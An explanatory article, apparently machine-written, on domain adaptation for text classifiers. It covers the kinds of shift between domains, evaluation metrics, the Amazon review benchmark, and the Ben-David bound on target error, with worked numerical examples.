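# Domain adaptation for text classification: the methods, the sentiment benchmark, and transfer to harmful-content detection

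## What domain adaptation is and why text classifiers fail in new domains

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with differences between the data people train a model on and the data they use it on. In text classification, someone typically has thousands of labelled texts from one domain, such as product reviews marked positive or negative. They need a classifier for another domain, such as film reviews, where few or no labels exist. The first is called the source domain and the second the target domain. Labelling takes time and money while unlabelled text is often free, so much of the field's work tries to make use of unlabelled target text. Jiang (2008), in *A Literature Survey on Domain Adaptation of Statistical Classifiers*, gives the example of a spam filter trained on a public collection of emails that then has to work in one person's inbox, which has a different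 mix of mail.

### Two kinds of text classifier

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed set. The simpler of the two common kinds is a linear model on word counts, which ignores word order and represents a text by how often each vocabulary word occurs in it. In sentiment classification, training on labelled examples gives each word a weight, positive for words found mostly in praise and negative for words found mostly in complaints. To classify a new text, the model multiplies each count by its weight and adds the products and a constant to get a score z. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts z into a probability between 0 and 1, and the model labels the text positive if the probability is above 0.5. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a film review in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, using six hand-made features instead of a whole vocabulary. The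 review has three positive words, weighted 2.5 each, and two negative words, weighted −5.0 each. Together with the smaller features and the constant, these give z = 0.833 and a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

Linear classifiers are an old method, but they train very quickly and sometimes perform nearly as well as much larger models, so the opinion paper *Linear Classifier* (2023) recommends running one alongside any advanced system.

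The other kind starts from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector of numbers and has already been trained on a lot of unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the best-known encoder, BERT, at Google on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The main training task was masked language modelling (MLM), which picks 15% of the words and word pieces in a passage at random, hides most of them, and trains the network to predict the originals from the words on either side. This requires no labelling because the answers are already in the text, and the network's internal numbers come to reflect how words are used in context.

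Turning BERT into a classifier takes one extra layer. The smaller version of BERT represents a text as 768 numbers, so a two-class task adds 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million or so. Training then continues on the labelled examples and adjusts all the weights together, which is called fine-tuning.

People can also skip training and ask a large language model for the label. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared this with fine-tuned encoders on four standard benchmarks. It found the encoders competitive, often better, and ten to a hundred times cheaper and faster. The language models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. The encoders also had 25,000 to 560,000 labelled training texts from the test domain, which people who need domain adaptation lack.

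### The lightweight film

In *A Comparative Study of Pivot Selection Strategies for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Cui, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues illustrate the standard failure with the word "lightweight". It is usually praise in reviews of phones, laptops and cameras, but in film reviews it is usually a complaint about a thin story.

Suppose that training on electronics reviews gives "lightweight" a weight of 1.8 (the numbers here are invented), and the classifier is then given a film review: "A lightweight plot and wooden acting." The words "plot", "wooden" and "acting" never occurred in the electronics reviews, so they have no weight, and "a" and "and" have weights near zero. The score therefore comes almost entirely from "lightweight". It is about 1.8, which gives a 0.86 probability that the review is positive, although the review makes two complaints about the film.

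The word "lightweight" had the wrong weight for films, and the phrase that would have made the sentiment clear had no weight. Collecting more labelled electronics reviews would fix neither problem and would, if anything, strengthen the classifier's association of "lightweight" with praise.

A pretrained encoder is better prepared for film reviews. Its pretraining text probably included "wooden acting", and it represents "lightweight" differently next to "laptop" than next to "plot". But all its fine-tuning labels came from electronics reviews, so it was never directly trained to link the language of film criticism to positive or negative sentiment.

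### Domains, and how many target labels there are

*Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) formally defines a domain as the set of possible inputs together with P(X), the probability of each input. A task is separate and consists of the set of labels and P(Y|X), the probability of each label given a text. In practice, researchers use "domain" much more loosely. It can mean a topic, a style, a genre or whatever one dataset contains, and Ramponi and Plank leave open whether Twitter is one domain or many.

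In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) define a domain by the joint probability of texts and labels. A narrower definition uses only the probability of texts. If two teams label comments under different rules for what counts as hateful, their datasets represent two tasks under the narrower definition, and domain adaptation in the strict sense does not apply. Under the wider definition they are two domains, which is how most people who move a hate-speech classifier between datasets treat them.

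Which methods are possible depends on how many labelled target texts there are:

- **None.** This is unsupervised domain adaptation, with labelled source text and only unlabelled target text. The hate-speech study *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) includes a typical recipe: continue BERT's masked language modelling on the unlabelled target texts, then fine-tune on the labelled source.
- **A few.** This is supervised domain adaptation. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) adjusts a detector of machine-written text with ten labelled texts per class from the new domain.
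- **Many.** Here it is possible to train on the target alone, and the source text is useful only if it adds something to that.

Wilson and Cook (2018), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, use "semi-supervised" for the case with some target labels, but warn that authors apply the names of these settings in different ways. It is therefore safer to check what data a study used. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, drew their unlabelled target texts from the same pool they later tested on. They call this standard practice, but it means the result does not show how well a classifier would handle texts that arrive afterwards. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, a company report on a Polish safety classifier, kept the new-domain benchmark out of training but chose their best model by its score on that benchmark, and they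 warn that this biases the score.

### Three ways for a domain to shift

The same ten short texts can show all three kinds of shift. The table gives invented counts per 100 reviews. The source column is a set of electronics reviews, and each other column is a possible target.

| Text | Label in the source | Source: electronics | Covariate shift: films | Label shift: complaints inbox | Concept shift: handheld games |
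|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery lasts for days | praise | 15 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| I loved it | praise | 15 | 25 | 3 | 15 |
| Great value | praise | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Very lightweight | praise | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10, **now a complaint** |
| Wonderful cast | praise | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen cracked in a week | complaint | 15 | 0 | 27 | 15 |
| A waste of money | complaint | 15 | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| I hated it | complaint | 10 | 15 | 18 | 10 |
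| Totally unpredictable | complaint | 10 | 0 | 18 | 10, **now praise** |
| Wooden acting | complaint | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

**Covariate shift** means that P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The mix of texts differs, but any given text would get the same label in both domains. In the films column, 40 of the 100 reviews are texts that never occurred in training. Covariate shift can hurt a classifier even without such gaps. Jiang explains, following the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, that when no model in the chosen family can match the true relation between text and label exactly, training favours models that are accurate on the texts common in the training domain, and different texts are common in the new one. *KinGDOM* (2020), a paper on sentiment adaptation, describes covariate shift as the predominant case in that field and attributes it mainly to changes of topic.

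**Label shift** means that the share of each class changes while the proportions of texts within each class stay the same. Jiang calls this class imbalance, and Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, call it prior shift. For example, praise might fall from 50 reviews in 100 to 10, with "I loved it" still one and a half times as common as "Great value". A classifier that labeled all ten texts correctly before the shift would still label them correctly.

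Real texts are often ambiguous, though, and then the class shares matter. Suppose a classifier trained on the balanced source gives a lukewarm review a 0.70 probability of being praise. The correction multiplies each class's probability by its target share divided by its source share, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Praise gets 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 and complaint gets 0.30 × 1.8 = 0.54. The corrected probability of praise is 0.14/0.68, or about 0.21, so the label changes from praise to complaint. The correction needs the target shares, which are unknown without labels. Lemberger and Panico show how to estimate them iteratively from the classifier's outputs on unlabelled target texts, provided the mix of texts within each class is the same in both domains.

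**Concept shift** means that the same text gets a different label in the new domain. To a reviewer of handheld games, "very lightweight" describes a game with little in it and "totally unpredictable" describes an exciting one. A classifier that was right about every source text now gets 20 in 100 target texts wrong. The counts in that column are identical to the source counts, so comparing the unlabelled texts would show no change, and no method can detect this kind of shift from unlabelled target text alone.

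The kind of shift depends partly on how the classifier represents the text. "The plot is lightweight" is a complaint in any domain, so for a model that takes in the whole sentence, the move from electronics to films is largely covariate shift. For a model that counts single words, the feature "lightweight" means something different in the two domains. Jiang notes more generally that a change of representation can alter both P(X) and P(Y|X), which is a good part of the argument for encoders.

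Context does not help a classifier when datasets have different labelling rules. Górski and colleagues label swearing aimed at nobody as "vulgar", not "hate", while a dataset with a single "offensive" label would mark the same sentence differently.

### Scoring a classifier in a new domain

Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. It misleads when one class is rare, as abuse usually is. If 50 of 1,000 comments are abusive, a classifier that flags nothing is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%. A second classifier flags 80 comments, 40 of them correctly, and misses the other 10 abusive ones. It makes 50 mistakes, so its accuracy is also 95%.

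Macro F1 distinguishes the two classifiers. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The classifier that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 on the abusive class and 0.97 on the other, so its macro F1 is 0.49. The second classifier has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.80 on the abusive class, which give an F1 of 0.62 for that class. Its macro F1 is 0.79.

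*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that two different formulas are called macro F1 and can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions. The one not used here averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. Opitz also shows that macro F1 changes with the class shares. If the second classifier were run on a collection that was half abusive, and it caught the same proportion of abusive texts and wrongly flagged the same proportion of the others as before, its macro F1 would rise from 0.79 to 0.88. Comparing macro F1 across two domains with different shares of abuse is therefore risky.

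ROC AUC, also written AUROC, measures only ranking, so it doesn't depend on the 0.5 cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. The proportion of abusive comments does not affect it. A classifier can have an excellent AUC and still be useless as deployed. If every abusive comment in the new domain scores 0.4 and every harmless one 0.1, the AUC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 catches nothing. Górski and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on unfamiliar text, where their model still ranked harmful texts above harmless ones well, but the probabilities it gave harmful texts had fallen sharply.

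Whatever the measure, a score on the target means little without reference points. Two useful ones are the source-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the source and applied to the target without adaptation, and a classifier trained on labelled target text. Calderon and colleagues show why both matter with a hypothetical model that scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on a new one. If a model trained on the new domain reaches only 80 there, the new domain is harder, and adaptation has only 5 of the 15 lost points to recover. If the model trained on the new domain reaches 70, the transferred model is already better.

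The amount of accuracy a classifier loses in a new domain varies widely. Calderon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a BERT-style encoder that is now dated, on six sets of reviews, five of them from the Amazon collection that became the field's standard test. The average F1 was 95.8 within a domain and 92.8 across domains, which does not fit well with the remark by Cui and colleagues that a transferred model is "often useless". In the worst pair of domains, though, the transferred model scored 19.8 points lower than one trained on the target domain.

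The distance between the training domain and the new domain seems to matter a good deal. Tran and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of fixed encoders, using restaurant and product reviews, and got a macro F1 of 0.85 to 0.91 on film reviews with or without adaptation. On financial news, their smallest encoder scored 0.309 without adaptation, which is lower than the roughly 0.38 from labelling every text positive. FinBERT, an encoder with extra pretraining on financial text, scored 0.902 with a classifier trained on the same reviews, also without adaptation. The financial test had only 93 texts, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but a gap of nearly 0.6 is unlikely to be due to chance.

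An encoder can lose as much performance in a new domain as a simpler model. Górski and colleagues tested a word-count model and an encoder on the same five-category safety task. Between familiar data and a benchmark of harmful requests, macro F1 fell from 0.868 to 0.462 for the word-count model and from 0.911 to 0.496 for the encoder. Most of the training texts were statements, while the benchmark consists of commands such as "write how to". The benchmark is also 97% crime-related, so a classifier that flags only crime, on every input, gets 0.910 on micro F1, a variant that pools the decisions for all categories before scoring. This kind of imbalance can also make the few labels available from a new domain misleading. Górski and colleagues fitted cut-offs on this benchmark, which contains almost no harmless text, and those cut-offs flagged crime on every safe input.

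## How product reviews became the standard test

Researchers have used one collection of Amazon product reviews to test most methods for adapting text classifiers. The collection first appeared in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* by Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), a paper on sentiment classification.

The field had little convincing test data at the time. In a January 2007 blog post about a workshop on learning when training and test data differ, the language-processing researcher Hal Daumé III wrote that most of the practical results there came from "unrealistic datasets", although enough real data existed to make artificial data unnecessary. Daumé made an exception for the work of Shai Ben-David and John Blitzer.

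### How the benchmark works

Amazon reviewers rate products from one to five stars, so every review comes with a label from the person who wrote it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) describe in *A theory of learning from different domains* how they sorted the reviews into two classes, counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and discarding the three-star reviews.

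The benchmark has four domains: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, plus several thousand more that serve as unlabelled text. Any domain can be the source and any of the other three the target, which makes 12 ordered pairs. For books-to-kitchen, a researcher trains a classifier on labelled book reviews, may also use unlabelled reviews from both domains, and measures its accuracy on labelled kitchen reviews. Papers usually report the 12 accuracies and their average.

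The reviews are messier than their two labels suggest. Ben-David and colleagues print a negative review whose writer loves how a deep fryer cooks but is returning a second one because of its faulty lid. A positive review from the same domain is about a device that stopped the neighbour's dogs from barking. The domain, "kitchen & housewares", is a shop department, and only some of its vocabulary is about cooking.

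### Measuring the loss from adaptation

The usual measure of what a classifier loses in a new domain is its error there minus the error of a classifier trained on that domain. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, write this as

t(S, T) = e(S, T) − e_b(T, T)

Here e(S, T) is the error on target T of a method trained on source S, and e_b(T, T) is the error of a plain linear classifier trained and tested on T. The difference t is the transfer loss, or adaptation loss.

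Blitzer and colleagues reported that their improved version of structural correspondence learning, a method that links the vocabularies of two domains, reduced the error due to adaptation by 46% on average compared with a supervised baseline, and by 30% compared with the original version of the method. The error due to adaptation is the extra error that comes from training on a different domain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear classifier gets 13% of kitchen test reviews wrong when trained on kitchen reviews and 22% wrong when trained on book reviews. The error due to adaptation is then 9 points. A 46% cut removes about 4 of those points, so the total error falls from 22% to about 18%. That is a useful gain, but smaller than a 46% cut in total error, which would lower it to about 12%.

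The measure has two weaknesses. First, a rise in error from 5% to 10% and a rise from 20% to 25% both count as a loss of 5 points, though the former doubles the number of mistakes. Glorot and colleagues therefore also averaged the ratio e(S, T)/e_b(T, T), which is 2 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. Second, the reference is always a linear classifier on raw word features. A method with a better representation of text can beat that reference even after transfer, which makes its loss negative, although it might still do better with target labels. Glorot and colleagues therefore separately reported how much their representation helped within a single domain. The problem is much larger for a pretrained encoder, which should be compared with the same encoder fine-tuned on the target.

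### Similar domains lose less

Blitzer and colleagues also tried to predict the loss before anyone labels target text. They used a version of the A-distance, which depends on how easily a classifier can distinguish source text from target text. To compute it, they pooled unlabelled reviews from two domains, trained a linear classifier to predict which domain each review came from, and recorded its error ε on held-out reviews. The distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance (ε = 0.5) and 2 if it is always right.

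They found that this distance correlates well with how well a sentiment classifier adapts from one domain to another, and suggested using it to decide which domains to label. For example, someone who can label only two of the four benchmark domains should pick one of books and DVDs and one of electronics and kitchen appliances, because the two domains in each pair are similar. Consistent with this, Ben-David and colleagues found that more distant sources gave higher error when the target was clothing reviews.

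Later studies broadly support the finding. *Domain Divergences* (2020), a survey with its own experiments on several tasks, compared many ways of measuring the difference between domains. Newer measures predicted the drop in performance best, but the traditional ones were still reliable indicators. *Divergence-Based Domain Transferability for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023) worked with 58 sentiment domains and used such measures as inputs to a regression model that ranks possible source domains for each target domain.

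The distance has limits as a predictor, however. It is the same in both directions, so the benchmark has only six distances for its 12 losses, and it cannot explain why books-to-kitchen might be harder than kitchen-to-books. It also depends on the representation. Glorot and colleagues trained a neural network on unlabelled reviews and found that its features made the domains easier to tell apart, yet sentiment classifiers transferred better with them than with raw words. Most importantly for other tasks, the distance uses no labels, so it cannot detect concept shift. It tracks the loss on product reviews partly because praise and complaint mean the same thing in every product category.

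### Why the field settled on it

Labels usually cost money, but customers had already supplied them for product reviews. Unlabelled reviews were plentiful, which suited methods that learn from unlabelled target text. The differences between domains were also easy to see and explain. Glorot and colleagues contrast kitchen reviews, with words like "malfunctioning", "reliable" and "sturdy", with DVD reviews, with words like "thrilling", "horrific" and "hilarious". A method that could learn that "sturdy" praises a saucepan roughly as "thrilling" praises a film was clearly useful.

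The collection was also convenient. With 2,000 labelled reviews per domain, a linear classifier trains in seconds, and a single download provides the data for 12 experiments. Machine learning researchers with no interest in language could use a ready-made matrix of word features without processing any text.

In 2011, Glorot and colleagues wrote that many studies of domain adaptation dealt exclusively with sentiment, and that a large majority of those used the Amazon reviews. In 2020, Ramponi and Plank tabulated neural methods for unsupervised domain adaptation by the language tasks they had been tested on. They found that sentiment analysis was over-represented and that testing across tasks was generally lacking. As far as they knew, researchers had applied neural methods based on pivot features (words that are frequent in both domains and signal the same class in both) only to sentiment.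 They concluded that the effectiveness of these methods "remains to be tested".

Domain-adversarial networks, which learn representations of text that hide its domain, had spread further. Researchers had tried them on grammatical analysis, finding relations between named things, and classification tasks such as detecting a writer's stance or spotting duplicate questions. Most applications, however, were to sentiment. The survey's description of its text classification column also includes intent classification and political data, but not hate speech or abuse.

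### What the design holds fixed

An experiment has to hold some things constant, and a benchmark that keeps the same ones constant for over a decade can make them look like facts about adaptation in general. The Amazon benchmark fixes at least five:

- Its classes are balanced. Exactly half the labelled reviews in each domain are negative. In the full Amazon collection, which covers more than 340,000 reviews of 22 product types, Glorot and colleagues count 12% negative for books, 14% for DVDs, 21% for kitchen and 22% for electronics. The extremes are 8% for music and 38% for software.
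- The label has one meaning. The same star rule defines "negative" in all four domains, and a complaint about a toaster is the same kind of thing as a complaint about a novel.
- All the text comes from one platform. The reviews have the same format, a title and a body, and their writers had the same purpose and roughly the same audience.
- One team collected every domain in the same way, and each label comes from the review's author. No annotator had to judge what a stranger meant.
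- The doubtful cases are missing, because the three-star reviews, where the writer was undecided or had mixed feelings, are not in the data.

Balancing the classes removed a real difference between domains. In the full collection, 88% of book reviews are positive, and the share of negative reviews is four and a half times as high for software as for music. The benchmark has no label shift, and accuracy is a fair summary of performance because the classes are balanced. Balancing also avoids a problem for methods that make source and target text look alike. These methods can perform worse when the two domains have different shares of negative reviews, because the texts should then differ.

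It matters even more that the label means the same thing in every domain. In another post, in November 2007, Daumé pointed out that theoretical work on domain adaptation assumes that some single classifier does reasonably well on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues thought this likely for reviews, because a classifier could give positive words a high positive weight and negative words a high negative weight, whatever the product. They therefore expected the ideal joint error (λ), the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the chosen family can reach, to be small enough to ignore. They also explained that this can't simply be checked in a new application, because anyone with enough labelled target text to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt.

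The assumption is only approximately true even for reviews, since a word like "lightweight" can change its meaning from one product to another. But such words are exceptions, and most expressions, such as "excellent" and "waste of money", keep their meaning. Collections of abusive language, by contrast, can differ in their class shares, rules, platforms and annotators all at once.

In 2010, Daumé also noticed that the tasks in the adaptation literature were typically about equally hard. He suspected that pairing an easy task with a closely related but much harder one would hurt performance on the easy one, at least for linear methods that pull the two sets of weights towards each other. The sentiment benchmark is poorly suited to testing this, because its four domains are departments of one shop, with 2,000 balanced reviews each.

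### Why scores in different papers do not compare

Papers that report accuracy on "the Amazon benchmark" have often used different data, a problem that began with the original release. In the accompanying notes (Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has a copy), the creators warn that the files of positive and negative reviews "aren't necessarily the splits we used". They had drawn reviews at random from all the files, ignoring the file names. Later researchers therefore made their own splits and their own choices about the rest of the setup.

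| Study | Labelled reviews per domain | Unlabelled reviews (books / DVDs / electronics / kitchen) | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues (2010) | 1,600 | 5,000 to 6,000 in each domain | Counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Glorot and colleagues (2011) | 1,600 for training, 400 for testing | 4,465 / 3,586 / 5,681 / 5,945 | Presence or absence of the 5,000 most frequent words and word pairs |
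| Ziser and Reichart (2017), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation* | 2,000 | 6,000 / 34,741 / 13,153 / 16,785 | Presence or absence of words and word pairs that occur at least 10 times |

The last version of the dataset has nearly ten times as many unlabelled DVD reviews as the one before it. For methods that learn from unlabelled text, this difference could affect results as much as the choice of method.

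Another widely used version is the matrix that Minmin Chen and colleagues prepared in 2012 to test a faster form of the network that Glorot and colleagues had used. Its 27,677 reviews match the total of 8,000 labelled and 19,677 unlabelled reviews that Glorot and colleagues reported. It covers about 1.1 million words and word pairs, of which most users keep the top 5,000. Every review has a label, including those that other versions treat as unlabelled, so some papers test on several thousand target reviews per domain, whereas Glorot and colleagues tested on 400.

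Some papers keep only the 400 most common words, which makes the methods faster but also changes the problem. The cut probably removes words like "hackneyed" or "heartwrenching", which make book reviews hard for a classifier trained on kitchen reviews. Losing these words removes some of the differences between domains that adaptation methods are meant to handle, so a method that does well on the remaining words may have had little difference to overcome.

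Chance adds to the problem. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 400 random test reviews has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 points, so chance alone could produce a result anywhere from 76% to 84%. Averaging over the 12 pairs reduces this error less than 12 separate test sets would, because the pairs share four test sets. Even if the results on all 1,600 test reviews were independent, the average would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Two papers that use different splits can easily differ by that much without either method being better.

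Ziser and Reichart wrote that published numbers are hard to compare directly because preprocessing, splits and classifiers differ. They reran three strong earlier methods under the same conditions as their own method. *Simplified Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) then used their data and preprocessing to make its results comparable with theirs. The safest comparisons are therefore between methods that the same people ran on the same split for one paper. Baselines copied from earlier papers deserve some suspicion unless the version of the data is clearly the same.

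### The successors

The first extensions kept the four domains and added text from outside Amazon. Ziser and Reichart used sentences from social media blogs as a fifth domain, but only as a target, which brought the number of pairs to 16. The blog test set had 3,995 positive and 3,091 negative sentences, so the classes were no longer exactly balanced. In 2018 they added airline reviews, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative labelled examples, as in the original domains. Using airlines as both source and target makes 20 ordered pairs. The airline reviews come from a different website, so the data is no longer limited to one platform, but the reviewers are still customers rating a purchase.

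Pengfei Liu, Xipeng Qiu and Xuanjing Huang of Fudan University published FDU-MTL in 2017. Fourteen of its 16 domains are types of Amazon product and two are collections of film reviews, with about 2,000 labelled texts in each domain. They built it for multi-task learning, where one model learns several related tasks at once, but adaptation researchers often train on 15 of the domains and test on the one left out. This is more realistic than training on a single domain. The labels are still positive or negative, in roughly equal numbers.

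Amazon-WILDS (2021), part of the WILDS set of benchmarks for shifts that occur in real applications, departs further from the original. Its domains are reviewers instead of product types, and the classifier predicts a rating from one to five stars. The test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. The main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, because a good average can hide poor accuracy for some reviewers. The standard fine-tuned encoder got about 72% of test reviews right on average but only about 54% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Part of this gap is probably concept shift on a small scale. One customer may write "does the job" and give five stars while another writes the same words and gives three, and the classifier can't distinguish the two customers from the text.

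Newer studies still use reviews, including one by Calderon and colleagues in 2023 and one by Tran and colleagues in 2026 that also uses financial news.

Ramponi and Plank had asked for a larger change in 2020. They wanted benchmarks with several tasks of increasing difficulty, more than one source at a time, and documentation of how the texts vary. They also asked dataset makers to publish each annotator's labels separately, so that others could study where annotators disagree. The Amazon benchmark has no such disagreement to study, because each review has one label, chosen by the review's writer.

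## When a classifier trained on one domain can work on another

How easily a classifier can tell two domains apart roughly predicts how much accuracy a sentiment classifier will lose when it is trained on one and used on the other. A theorem that limits a classifier's error in the target domain explains why. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the first version in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). Ben-David and colleagues gave the now standard version in a 2010 journal paper, where they also tested the theory on Amazon reviews.

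### The bound

Start with a family of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of word features. For every classifier h in the family,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error is the share of source texts that h labels wrongly. Anyone with labelled source text can estimate it.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the family's classifiers behave on the two domains. Two classifiers from the family disagree on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two shares for any pair of classifiers. It ranges from 0 to 2 and can be measured without labels, because whether two classifiers disagree about a text doesn't depend on its true label.

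The last term, λ, is the ideal joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the family can reach. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both domains, and one trained only on the source will probably do badly on the target. The source may contain useful information even then. If every label were reversed in the target, a classifier that was perfect on the source would get every target text wrong, but flipping its predictions would make them all correct.

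The ten invented review texts show how the terms add up. Suppose the family can give each text either label, and the trained classifier labels every source text correctly.

- **From electronics to handheld games.** The mix of texts is the same, so the divergence is 0. "Very lightweight" and "totally unpredictable" make up 20 in 100 reviews and swap labels, so any classifier gets each of them wrong in exactly one domain, and λ is 0.20. The bound therefore allows a target error of 0.20, which is exactly the error the classifier makes.
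- **From electronics to films.** One classifier can be right about all the texts in both domains, so λ is 0. Four texts are more common in film reviews, by 55 in 100 in total, so half the divergence is 0.55. The bound allows a target error of 0.55. The actual error is at most 0.40, because the classifier can go wrong only on the two texts it never saw, "wonderful cast" and "wooden acting".

### Why it holds

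The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about a target text, then either h* is wrong about it too, or h and h* disagree about it. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target texts on which h and h* disagree.
2. By the definition of the divergence, the share of target texts on which h and h* disagree exceeds the corresponding share of source texts by at most ½ d(S, T).
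3. If h and h* disagree about a source text, one of them is wrong about it. So the share of source texts on which they disagree is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

The bound is often loose because step 2 of the proof uses the worst pair of classifiers in the whole family, although only the pair h and h* matters.

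### What changed after 2006

The 2006 theorem used a different divergence, the largest difference between the domains in the share of texts that a single classifier marks positive, instead of the share on which two classifiers disagree. But step 2 uses the texts on which h and h* disagree, and the family may contain no classifier that marks exactly those texts positive.

An invented example shows why the correction to the 2006 divergence matters. Suppose each text has two numerical features, both following the standard bell curve around zero, and a text is positive if its second feature is above zero. The two features always have the same sign in the source domain and opposite signs in the target domain. A linear classifier that uses only the first feature is right about every source text and wrong about every target text. For any linear classifier, the shares of source and target texts it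 marks positive differ by at most 25 percentage points, so the 2006 divergence is only 0.5. With no source error and λ at 0, the 2006 theorem would limit the target error to 0.5, but it is actually 1. The corrected divergence compares the classifier that uses the first feature with the one that uses the second. They agree on every source text and disagree on every target text, so the divergence is 2, and half of it gives the correct limit of 1.

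In 2007, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues made the correction, which they called "small", in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. They also introduced the form with pairs of classifiers, which the 2010 paper kept. The 2007 and 2010 papers give each domain its own labelling rule, whereas the 2006 paper assumed one rule for both. This change brought concept shift into the theory as part of λ.

### Estimating the divergence

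In practice researchers estimate the simpler 2006 quantity, which is the A-distance already used to compare the review domains. Its formula follows from a little algebra. Give the domain classifier, the one that tells source from target, equal numbers of texts from each domain, and suppose it marks a share a of the source texts and a share b of the target texts as "source". Its error is err = ½(1 − a) + ½b, so a − b = 1 − 2·err. The A-distance is twice the largest such gap, and for the best domain classifier it is therefore

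A-distance = 2(1 − 2·err)

If the domain classifier misclassifies 5% of texts, the A-distance is 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8. Half of that adds 0.9 to the limit on target error, which makes the limit practically useless. If the classifier misclassifies 45% of texts, barely better than chance, the A-distance is 2(1 − 0.90) = 0.2, which adds only 0.1.

This does not give a real guarantee, because the bound needs a figure at least as large as the true divergence and the estimate is too low for two reasons. First, finding the best linear domain classifier is computationally intractable in general, and an imperfect one gives a smaller distance. Second, even the exact A-distance would be no larger than the divergence over pairs of classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this and use the estimate because it needs only ordinary classifier training.

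The other problem is sample size. The 2010 theorem adds a term for sampling error when the number of unlabelled texts is finite, and this term grows with the flexibility of the family of classifiers. For their linear classifiers on 1,600 features and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, this term alone is about 9, although no error can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews from each domain.

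The theory is more useful for ranking domains than for predicting error rates. With clothing reviews as the target, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues measured distances of 0.336 for kitchen appliances, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books, on a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 1. More distant sources gave higher error, but the distances for books and DVDs are above one half, the error rate from guessing on balanced reviews.

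### An experiment on part-of-speech tagging

The 2006 paper tested the theory on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. The source domain was financial news from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target domain was abstracts of biomedical papers. The paper used only 100 labelled sentences, about 2,500 words, for training, and a million unlabelled words, half from each domain, to estimate the A-distance.

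Ben-David and colleagues compared three ways of representing a word and its context. The first used 3 million raw yes-or-no features. The second multiplied these by a matrix of random values to compress them into 200 numbers. The third also used 200 numbers, but produced them with structural correspondence learning, the vocabulary-linking method.

| Representation | Training loss on financial news | A-distance | Tagging error on biomedical text |
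|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

By the formula above, the domain classifier was wrong about 5% of the time on raw features and 44% to 45% of the time on the other two. The random projection made the domains nearly indistinguishable, but it discarded much of the information about grammar, and the tagger got more than half the biomedical words wrong. (According to one sentence in the paper, the random projection made far fewer errors than the raw features, but this contradicts both the table and the paper's argument that random projections reveal no useful structure.) Structural correspondence learning had almost the same A-distance as the random projection but kept the training loss low, and it had the lowest tagging error of the three.

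This fits the theory, in which low divergence helps only if source error is also low. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only three representations and one pair of domains. The gain over raw features was 3.7 points, much less than one might expect from the fall in A-distance from 1.796 to 0.211.

The paper also proposed choosing a representation by directly minimising a combination of training error and A-distance. Adversarial training later put this idea into practice by training an encoder to increase a domain classifier's error.

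### Why unlabelled text cannot reveal λ

Source error and divergence are at least partly measurable without target labels. λ isn't, because it includes the target error of h*.

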